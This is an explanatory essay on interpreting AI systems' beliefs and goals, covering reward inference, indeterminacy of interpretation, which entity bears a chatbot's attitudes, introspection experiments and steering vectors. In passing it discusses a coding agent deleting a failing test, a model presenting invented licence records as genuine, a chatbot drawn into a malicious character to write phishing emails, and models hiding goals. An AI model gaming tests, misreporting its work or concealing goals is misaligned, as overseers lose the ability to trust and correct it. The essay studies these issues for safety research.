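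David Lewis allowed the interpreter more evidence, including every physical fact about Karl and his brain. The interpreter has to "solve for the rest", which means Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words.

Dennett's intentional stance returns to behaviour as the basis for interpretation. The interpreter assumes that a system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and predicts its actions from those beliefs and desires. If this works well enough, Dennett holds, the system really does have them. Keeling and Street (2026) explain his standard for "well enough" in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. A pattern is real if describing it is more efficient than listing every detail of the thing that contains it. Their example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by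 simple rules. Anyone who spots a glider, a small shape that travels diagonally across the grid, can predict where it will be later without calculating every cell. Dennett accepted that two different patterns of belief might fit a person equally well, and thought that no deeper fact would then decide between them.

Like Lewis, Chalmers lets the interpreter look inside the system, but he uses computational facts instead of physical ones. Researchers can obtain nearly all of these facts for an AI system. But there is no general method for determining whether a program will ever stop running, so an interpreter might be unable to identify an attitude that depended on that.

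### The argument from indeterminacy

The worry that the facts may not settle one interpretation of an AI system comes from Quine and Davidson. A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, applies it to thought logging.

1. A system has whatever attitudes the best interpretation gives it.
2. The best interpretation is the one that fits the facts about the system and meets certain general standards, such as making it mostly rational.
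3. Two or more incompatible interpretations can do this equally well.
4. In such cases, no fact about the system makes one of them correct.
5. A thought log has to use one of them, so its entries depend partly on choices made by whoever built it.

Someone who holds the representational account of belief will reject premise 1, which is interpretivism. But they still have to explain what determines a stored belief's content, and the disjunction problem showed how hard that is. Chalmers doesn't rely on interpretivism either, but the use theories he draws on can also fail to determine a single content.

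Premise 2 requires a list of standards for interpretations, and a longer list leaves fewer rival interpretations. The abstract concludes that researchers must either give up interpretivism or defend standards strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

Even if premise 3 is true, the rival interpretations may differ harmlessly. Davidson compared attributing beliefs to measuring temperature, where 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit record the same fact. The argument is a problem for safety research only if some rivals disagree about something that matters.

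### An agent that always takes coffee

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how to construct such rivals. They wanted to know whether an AI could learn what people want by watching them. People often fail to do what would get them what they want, so behaviour depends on two unknowns. One is the reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The other is the planner p, which turns those values into choices and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy π, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation:

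p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to work out p and R. Suppose an agent always chooses coffee over tea. Three of the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe would produce this behaviour.

| Reading | Value of coffee | Value of tea | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It likes coffee and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| It prefers tea and always chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
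| It has no preference | 0 | 0 | Takes coffee whatever the values are |

Watching the agent for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. The online post *Learning human preferences* calls this black-box knowledge. They also prove, more generally, that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

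The readings imply different ways to help the agent. An assistant ordering for the agent should choose coffee if the first row of the table is right, tea if the second is, and either if the third is. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how bad a wrong guess is by regret, the gap between the reward a course of action brings and the most any course could have brought. They cite a theorem that, whatever the assistant does, its regret would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function.

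The same happens if the agent gets better at planning. A coffee-lover that plans better still takes coffee, while a tea-lover that took coffee only because it planned badly switches to tea. Similarly, we could interpret a coding agent that deletes a failing test as pursuing a bad aim well or a good aim badly. The first interpretation predicts that a more capable successor will hide its deletions better, and the second predicts that it will fix the code.

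### Why the simplest reading isn't always the right one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't pick out the reading we want.

Any pair that fits the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function gives π. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But each pair in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions. To build the coffee-lover, for example, the program gives a value of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then takes the highest. The pairs in the table are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair could be:

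K(pair in the table) ≤ K(any fitting pair) + c

where c is the small cost of the extra instructions.

Simplicity therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the three readings of the coffee drinker, and for a human being it favours the wrong readings. A sensible account of a person has to include how far each bias distorts their choices, which takes a lot of information. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that treats everything a person does as exactly what they wanted can leave out all this information and so be simpler.

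Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about human complexity as a conjecture, supported by examples. Another of their results doesn't depend on it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any reading that fits, however sensible, produces another reading that predicts the same behaviour, because the two reversals cancel out. The program for the new reading is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who wants to live and is good at staying alive from someone who wants to die and is extremely bad at it.

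One could avoid these results by inventing a programming language in which the intended reading has a one-letter name, but then the choice of language would determine which reading is simplest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but other wrong pairs would meet the requirement.

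People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and suggest adding some to AI systems that learn from people. The assumptions vary between people, though, and in a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

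The same assumptions are less reliable when researchers interpret an AI system. We rightly reject the idea that a neighbour who always orders coffee secretly wants tea, because we know a lot about people. We know much less about how an artificial agent's planning could go wrong, so an interpretation that would be absurd for a neighbour might be worth testing for a network.

### Putnam's permutation and Lewis's natural properties

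Hilary Putnam argued that reference is open to a similar trick. Take any rule that pairs each thing in the world with a thing, using everything exactly once. Change what every name refers to according to this rule, and change what every predicate applies to in the same way. With f for the rule, the change is

"a is F" now means that f(a) is among the things that f assigns to the Fs

and this holds exactly when a was an F to begin with. Every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false.

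For example, in a world with only three things, the rule could take Rex the dog to the Moon, the Moon to Paris, and Paris to Rex. In the original language, "barks" applies only to Rex. In the new one, "Rex" refers to the Moon and "barks" applies only to the Moon, so "Rex barks" is still true. "Paris barks" is still false, because "Paris" now refers to Rex and "barks" no longer applies to him.

We could reinterpret a model's internal states in the same way without changing any of the relations among them. This is a problem for theories that base content on structure alone. The natural language autoencoder that swaps "cat" and "dog" is a small practical example.

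The obvious reply is that dogs, not the Moon, cause a model's *Rex* state through what people write about Rex. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence containing the word "cause", which we could reinterpret too. Lewis and others found this unconvincing. If causation connects a state with Rex, it does so whatever anybody means by "cause".

Lewis added the constraint that a state is more likely to mean something natural. Natural properties, in his sense, mark real similarities between things, while other properties are arbitrary collections. Having a certain electric charge is a natural property, but being either the Moon or a teaspoon is not. The constraint favors an interpretation that makes "barks" apply to dogs over one that makes it apply to the Moon, and it also counts against *horse or cow at night*. Lewis thought the difference between natural and unnatural properties exists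 in the world and is not just a preference of the interpreter's.

Preferring interpretations that use natural properties deals well with Putnam's scrambled readings, but it is a doubtful guide to what a network has learned. In the Othello network, a disc's colour seems at least as natural a property as belonging to whoever moves next, yet experiments suggest that the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours". Naturalness also can't settle the case of the coffee drinker, because all three readings concern the same two drinks. Excluding the frustrated tea-lover requires charity, which counts against interpretations in which an agent chooses the worst option every time.

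### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern behaviour, but an appendix to their paper considers what an interpreter could learn from the agent's algorithm. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only two cards would let Bob beat her, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches Bob's bet and the better hand wins. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his manner that he has the better hand. In this situation, the two aims are exact opposites.

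Her decision is the same whichever aim she has, but we could tell which one it is from the algorithm she uses. If she wants the money, the algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. If she wants Bob to win, it estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50%.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if the variable names in the algorithm mean what they appear to mean. A neural network's activations have no names. A researcher would first have to discover, perhaps with a probe and an intervention, that one activation stands for the chance of winning, and so would again have to rely on the theories of content.

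Internal evidence can still show whether the coffee drinker compares its options at all. If changing an activation that seems to hold the value of tea makes the agent switch drinks, it isn't following a fixed rule. Distinguishing the other two readings is harder. Suppose the network stores 5 for coffee and 2 for tea and takes the higher number. The agent likes coffee if the numbers are values, but is choosing the worse option if they are costs. Many philosophers would say that a number used this way is a value, because wanting something means being disposed to bring it about. On that view, the perverse tea-lover differs from the coffee-lover only if something else in the system favours tea. Researchers can look for this, for example in a separate long-term plan that choosing coffee keeps frustrating.

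The ambiguity also affects much simpler mechanisms. Suppose an electronic part has two inputs, and its output voltage is high only if both inputs are high. If high voltage means "true", the part computes AND. If low voltage means "true", its output is true whenever at least one input is true, so it computes OR. An engineer chooses between these descriptions by looking at how the rest of the machine uses the output, but swapping the meanings of high and low voltage throughout the machine would produce another consistent description.

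Experiments suggest that more than one explanation often fits the same network. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation of some very small networks that computed logical functions. Often several different subsets of a network reproduced its behaviour, and one subset could fit several algorithms. An explanation of a larger network has to fit more evidence, but there are also far more candidates.

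### One true decomposition

Researchers have to divide a network into parts before they can explain how it works. Williams and colleagues say it is commonly assumed that there is one correct way to do this. Interpretability papers refer to a network's "true" features, or to "carving neural networks at their joints".

Feature splitting is a problem for this assumption. When researchers train sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same activations, the larger ones have more units with narrower meanings. A small one might have a single unit for bridges, while a larger one has separate units for suspension bridges and railway bridges. The network being interpreted is the same in both cases, and nobody has a principled way to choose the right autoencoder size.

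Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no right size for the parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the one true division of the living world. They can take an activity such as a neuron firing for granted in one explanation and explain it in another at a lower level. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different decompositions to suit different purposes. Detecting deception, for example, may require different parts from controlling a model's outputs.

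The reply is convincing when the descriptions are compatible. A unit for bridges and a unit for suspension bridges can both be accurate, just as a map of a country and a map of one of its towns can. But the reply doesn't help with Alice, who either wants Bob's money or wants him to have it. Chalmers also calls himself a pluralist, but he means that a system can have both an algorithmic explanation and one in terms of attitudes, which doesn't imply that it can have two conflicting sets of attitudes.

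One cautious policy for thought logging is to record only the attitudes that all acceptable interpretations share. If behaviour were the only constraint, the log for the coffee drinker would then record that it took coffee but not what it wanted. Adding charity and evidence from interventions would give a fuller log. As the argument from indeterminacy holds, the log's contents would depend on the standards researchers adopt. But researchers can test those standards by checking whether the resulting logs predict what happens when someone edits the network, trains it further or gives it more time to plan. If two logs predict the same results in every such test, safety researchers lose little by leaving open which is correct.

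### The network, the conversation and the character

The thoughts in a thought log also have to be attributed to something. In an entry such as "it wants to help", "it" could refer to several things, because one set of weights serves many conversations at once and one conversation can move between machines.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks which of these things has the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out Chalmers's candidates and his reasons for choosing between them.

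- The model is the network's design and weights. Chalmers rejects it because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different conversations to have one set of attitudes.
- A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model. But successive replies in a conversation may come from New York, Texas and California, and each machine may be handling many other conversations.
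- A virtual instance is the model running on one conversation, on whatever hardware. Its weakness is that some services switch to a different model partway through.
- A thread is a series of instances, each of which takes over the text of the conversation from the one before. It survives a switch of model, and Chalmers chooses it for this reason.

Murray Shanahan and two colleagues had proposed in 2023 that a chatbot be described as playing a role. People can then say that the character believes or wants something, as they do about a character in a play, without saying the same of the network. This is as cautious about minds as Chalmers's prefix "quasi-". But Chalmers identifies a definite thing that holds the attitudes throughout a conversation, whereas Shanahan and colleagues think the network may be maintaining many possible characters at once.

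Their example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. So the chatbot seems never to have settled on one, although a person who gave the same answers would have. Current models that reason before answering could write an object in their private notes and stick to it, so this no longer holds for every chatbot. The example still shows how an interpretation can fit a whole conversation and be wrong about what produced it.

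Congdon uses role play to argue against Chalmers. A prompt telling a model to act as a villain immediately reverses its quasi-beliefs, and another can make it behave like a Python interpreter and output only code. If one instruction can do this, Congdon argues, the word "belief" doesn't describe much, and it may be better to say that these systems predict and steer. This conclusion goes too far if something in the model stays the same while it plays the role, just as an actor who plays a murderer doesn't acquire a murderer's beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact. A different kind of training, which made models malicious in general, changed those representations more. Some roles therefore seem to be only performances, while others change what the model represents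 as true.

### What connects one step to the next

The text of a conversation links the parts of Chalmers's thread. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks this link is too weak. He argues that when different machines produce the replies and share only a transcript, the companion users seem to be talking to throughout is an illusion.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries forward much more than text. It stores intermediate results as it processes each token and uses them when processing later ones. By the 101st token, the open model Llama 3 70B has 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this stored information, such as Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit", resembles a mental state.

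For the same reason, they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. A new model can't use the old model's stored results and has to build its own from the text. If a service switched models after the words "His hunger", the plan for "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might finish with "grew into a lifelong habit". When the same model moves to another machine, it usually rebuilds its stored results too, but they come out almost identical. On this account, plans may not survive a switch of model even though the text does, so a thought log's entry for an intention should end at the switch unless researchers find the intention again in the new model.

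They also propose that the bearer could be a character, meaning a stable set of values and traits that a model can return to. It could be the stretch of one conversation in which the character is active, or the machinery in the model that produces the character wherever it appears. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious and asked the model who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten replies. They then moved the stored results for the model's own earlier words about 15% towards its usual assistant character, without changing the text. In all ten new replies, the model called itself a "language model". The experiment is preliminary, but it suggests that a character persists partly through these stored results.

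Keeling and Street argue, against Birch, that a chatbot's character exists in the exchange between the user and the model, as each tries to predict the other, so it can survive a change of machine or model. They compare this with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which two friends, Roberta and Callum, play a queen and a bard. Attributing beliefs to the queen and the bard helps predict the game, but two minds explain it more simply than four, so the characters don't count as having minds of their own. Keeling and Street hold that this reasoning doesn't rule out a chatbot's character, because treating the network as a player with a mind doesn't explain the exchange better.

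This is the weakest step in their case. If some of a network's representations of truth stay the same while it plays different parts, it may be useful to treat the network as a player after all. Their conclusion also depends on a view like Dennett's, which they adopt only for the sake of argument.

### One ascription, several bearers

Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment that shows why the choice matters. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model prefers a task. When the model was its usual assistant self, the reading along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model took on a malicious character, the same direction gave a high reading for phishing.

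A chatbot might refuse to write a phishing email, then eagerly write one later in the same conversation, after the user has gradually drawn it into a malicious character. Whether "it doesn't want to write phishing emails" is true depends on what "it" refers to.

| Bearer | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|
| The model | Not without a condition, because what it prefers depends on the character |
| The thread or virtual instance | True at first and false later, so it changed its mind |
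| The assistant character in this conversation | True for as long as that character was active |
| The assistant character in every conversation | Still true, because a different character wrote the email |
| A role, on Shanahan and colleagues' view | True of the part the model was playing at first, whatever the network wants |

These answers affect what counts as evidence. If the desire belongs to the thread, the assistant's refusals in other conversations are weak evidence about this one. If it belongs to the assistant character wherever that character appears, those refusals are good evidence about the character, but no evidence about how easily a user could replace it with another. A developer deciding whether to release the system needs to know about the model, in particular which inputs bring out which preferences.

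The same goes for belief. Beckmann and Butlin report that Lampinen and colleagues found a truth direction that changes with the character. A truth probe may therefore detect what the current character takes to be true rather than what the underlying network represents. When the model reported its invented licence records as genuine, the probe could read "true" because the model was playing a sincere office worker, even if other activations still represented the records as fake.

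Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating the same reply many times, a check that needs no access to the model's internals. A model that has stored a false fact should keep repeating it, while one that is making something up will tend to give different details each time. The check can show that the licence records were invented, but not whether anything in the system meant to deceive. Shanahan and colleagues also warn against taking comfort in the idea of role play, because a system that only plays a dangerous character, by writing phishing emails for example, can do as much harm as one that means it. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) considers whether it could ever make sense to describe such "mere" simulations of people as conscious.

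## Introspection and self-report

Inferring a network's beliefs and goals from its activations is slow, and the results are uncertain. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) raised the possibility that researchers could one day ask a model about its beliefs and goals instead. The answers would be most useful if models can introspect.

Introspection is a way of knowing one's own states that doesn't depend on evidence other people also have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. People know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by what they say and do. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. This access can be real but imperfect. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

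### Accurate reports without introspection

A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions models that correctly call themselves transformer-based language models because developers trained them to. Models are also trained on many descriptions of thoughts and feelings, so they can write convincing ones about themselves regardless of what is happening inside them.

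In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection that would still include some reports of this kind. Under this definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model wrote a sentence and then judged from it whether its own temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, was high or low.

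Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) replied with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. He can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer. The researchers therefore count a model as introspecting only if its way of learning about its own states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

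They then repeated the temperature experiment with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models' temperatures, and no better than chance. But temperature is an unusually hard test. The program applies it after the network finishes calculating, so the network gets information about it only from the resulting tokens.

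### Predicting one's own behaviour

Early studies mostly checked whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. In 2022, for example, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state how confident it was in its answers, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. This doesn't show that GPT-3 was introspecting, because an outsider can also tell that some questions are hard. The philosopher Robert Long argued in 2023 that nothing about language models rules out introspection, and proposed training them to introspect. He then worked with Binder and colleagues on an experiment that compared a model's knowledge of itself with a well-informed outsider's knowledge of it.

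In one experiment, a model was trained to answer questions about what it would do, such as what the second letter of its reply to a certain prompt would be. A different model was trained on the same number of facts about the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks, without writing out any reasoning.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
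|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one model being generally better. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude, but didn't train it on any new questions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

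Models' advantage in predicting their own behavior disappeared in the cases most relevant to safety. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. Models also couldn't predict features of their longer outputs, such as whether their review of a film would be positive.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of its reply, a model would work out the reply internally and read off the letter. This would explain why self-prediction fails for long replies. It would also make the result less impressive, since someone can predict their answer to a sum by doing the sum, without observing their own mind. Another explanation is that any model predicts similar models well, and each model is most similar to itself. The survey *Agentic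 Large Language Models* reports that when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues comes closer to testing reports about goals. They trained GPT-4o to choose flats, fridges and other things for 100 imaginary people, each with random weights on five features. The training data contained thousands of choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much each feature mattered. Its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights that actually drove its choices, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without this training, the model's guesses correlated at only 0.10. Training the model to report accurately raised the figure from 0.54 to 0.74 for kinds of choice not covered by that training.

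Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. But the training could have stored a tendency to choose in a certain way and, separately, a fact about that tendency. The model might then report the fact without using whatever drives its choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests for this by checking whether a report and the behaviour it describes share a cause inside the network. Experiments on 32 pairs of specially trained models gave several signs of a shared cause. The models also learned a behaviour much earlier in training than they learned to report it, so for a while a model can misdescribe a new tendency.

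### Placing a concept in the activations

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, first released his study in 2025. It sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that notices from its strange replies that someone has manipulated it fails this condition.
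- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before reporting it. A model pushed towards the word "love" might end the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" and register nothing until then.

To meet the second condition, Lindsey put known concepts into the network, a method he calls concept injection. For example, he recorded a model's activations when someone asked about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. This gave a direction for *bread*, which he added to the activations at one layer, at a chosen strength, as in other steering experiments.

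The model read a prompt explaining that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asking whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the injected concept and then named it. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one.

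Several controls addressed simpler explanations. Injections didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions. Random directions had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. Injecting a concept such as bread might also have made the model answer yes because that answer let it go on to discuss bread. Lindsey therefore allowed the model to discuss any concept after answering no, and the detection rate was still 18%.

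In another experiment, he wrote a word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said that the word was an accident. If he had injected the concept *bread* earlier in the conversation, the model more often said that the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The model was apparently using its earlier activations to answer, which is better evidence of introspection than a report that something feels odd.

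Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed. They also described the injected thoughts as intrusive or vivid, but nothing in the experiment supports those details.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models can detect that a concept has been injected without reliably identifying which one. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at the best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%.

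"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, they should have made near misses instead, such as "sea" for *ocean*.

Lederman and Mahowald explain the correct answers without introspection. Injecting *bread* makes a model more likely to say "bread", so it will sometimes name the concept when asked to guess. Three more results support this:

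- When they stopped the injection before the model replied, it detected injections about as often as before. It mentioned the right concept much less often, though only for injections in the middle and later layers.
- Wrong concepts appeared after about 12 words of the reply. Correct ones took longer, up to about 43 words on average, as if the injection needed time to overcome the default guess.
- When they made the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, its naming improved more than its detection.

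Even detection needs careful controls, because during injections the models often said yes when asked whether *another* model had received a thought, which they couldn't have known. At one setting, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on layers where the models claimed injections in themselves more often than they made any of these false claims. They first took the gap between reports about self and others as evidence of direct access, but withdrew that claim after finding that the longer prompt used to ask about the other model could explain the gap.

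### Replications and replies in 2026

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) traces how Gemma3-27B detects injections. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of components each respond to certain kinds of disturbance. Together they suppress a smaller set of "gate" components in later layers, which normally make the model answer no. Resetting the gates to their usual level during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Different concepts activate different early components but affect the same gates, which would explain how a model can detect a change without identifying it. The model used largely separate mechanisms to name the concept.

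The same work suggests that ordinary tests underestimate detection. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, and this seems to make them deny having inner states. Removing the direction responsible for refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) also found signs of detection in a model's probabilities when its written answer was no. They injected the concept only during the first turn of the conversation, so the model must have used results stored from that turn, which they think also carry information about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them.

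Training can make models better at naming injected concepts. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained a model that detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts it hadn't met in training, so Lederman and Mahowald's result doesn't reflect a fixed limit of language models. But the training may have created a special-purpose decoder, much like the separately trained systems that put activations into words.

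Singh and colleagues ask what detection consists of. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large would be accurate but not introspective. To test whether models detect interventions or just anything unusual, the researchers added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The models still couldn't tell the two cases apart when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer.

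This is good evidence that the models don't track injections as such. It is weaker evidence against introspection because, as Singh and colleagues accept, a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. A person with a tune stuck in their head, for example, may not know how it got there. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to introspection. It reports experiments that change the activations while keeping the text fixed, and interprets the results as a functional form of metacognition, in which a model processes information about its state and regulates whether to report it.

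In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations during one of nine numbered sentences. They then asked the model which sentence it was, so it couldn't pass by saying yes. The fully pretrained OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time when they disturbed the first layer, but only 37.7% when they disturbed a slightly later one. Early in pretraining, a linear probe already found the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. Probes beat chance even on networks with random weights. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so a model that learns to report it may have no access to anything subtler.

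### Asking about beliefs and goals

If the model that invented licence records admits it when asked, the admission may not come from introspection. A second model could reach the same conclusion from the transcript, which shows that the tool was broken.

For many beliefs, a model's honest report will usually be right even if the model can't monitor itself at all. The philosopher Alex Byrne argues that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. In the same way, a model can report whether it believes that Tripoli is in Libya by working out where Tripoli is.

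Goals are harder for a model to report accurately, because when it considers which outcomes are good, it may only produce the answer that training rewarded. It could sincerely say that it wants to help while something else drives its choices. A model that had good access to its goals could also hide them better, a risk that Lindsey mentions. So if a model admits to a goal, that is a useful lead to check, but its denial is weak evidence that the goal is absent.

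A convincing test could start from Plunkett and colleagues' random weights, which a model could not learn from reading text. Researchers would compare the model's reports with the predictions of a second model that had seen the same text and examples of the first one's behaviour. They would then change the internal state that drives the model's choices and see whether the reports changed to match. They would also have to rule out what Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, where an intervention produces a correct report without acting through the state being reported, as when injecting *bread* simply makes a model say "bread".

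Results also depend on how the tests are scored. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes tests that show an image-processing model a picture of one thing, such as a laptop, and inject the concept of another, such as *airplane*. The model gets full credit only if it reports an injection, names the airplane as a thought and doesn't claim to see an airplane. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, adds sham trials to measure how often models report interventions that didn't happen. Singh and colleagues also suggest checking how the rest of the network uses the internal state behind a report. If that state represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality and make the model less confident in its answers.

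Most of these experiments concern states that researchers created, because the researchers then know the right answer. But an auditor needs to know about goals that a model acquired and nobody intended. Auditors need to check reports about those goals against the model's behaviour and internals, at least until self-reports have proved reliable on goals that researchers planted and hid.

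## Steering through representations and training

Auditors who find an unintended goal in a model can try to change it by altering the model's activations each time it runs, or by training the model further, which changes its weights. They need to know what the activations represent to alter them well, and they need some idea of how learning produces goals to train the model well. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several accounts of how learning produces goals.

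### Making a steering vector

Researchers run a model in two conditions that differ in one respect, such as polite and rude prompts, and record the activations h at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (average of h in the first condition) − (average of h in the second)

While the model works on a new input, they add a multiple of this vector to its activations:

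h → h + αv

A larger α changes the activations more, and a negative α changes them in the opposite direction. If the averages were (5, 2) and (3, 2), v would be (2, 0), so steering would change only the first number. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but subtracting the averages still cancels whatever the two conditions have in common.

Each pair of prompts gives its own difference, and these differences may point in different directions, which their average doesn't show. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better the more closely the individual differences line up with their average. When they don't line up, the model probably doesn't represent the behaviour along any single direction.

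### Redirecting a maze-solver

An early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, used a small maze-solving network. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which they always put in or near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went towards the corner instead. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the internal states responsible.

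The researchers found that 11 of the 128 grids of activations about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position. To check that the network used these 11 grids, they replaced the grids' contents with activations from a different maze. The network's favoured move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. When they set just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, the network often walked to the matching part of the maze instead of the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than any edit, so the network probably had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

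Mini and colleagues call these states goal representations, but the edit seems to change where the network represents the cheese as being, rather than how strongly cheese attracts it. Similarly, someone who is wrongly told that the bakery has moved will walk to the new address without wanting bread any more or less.

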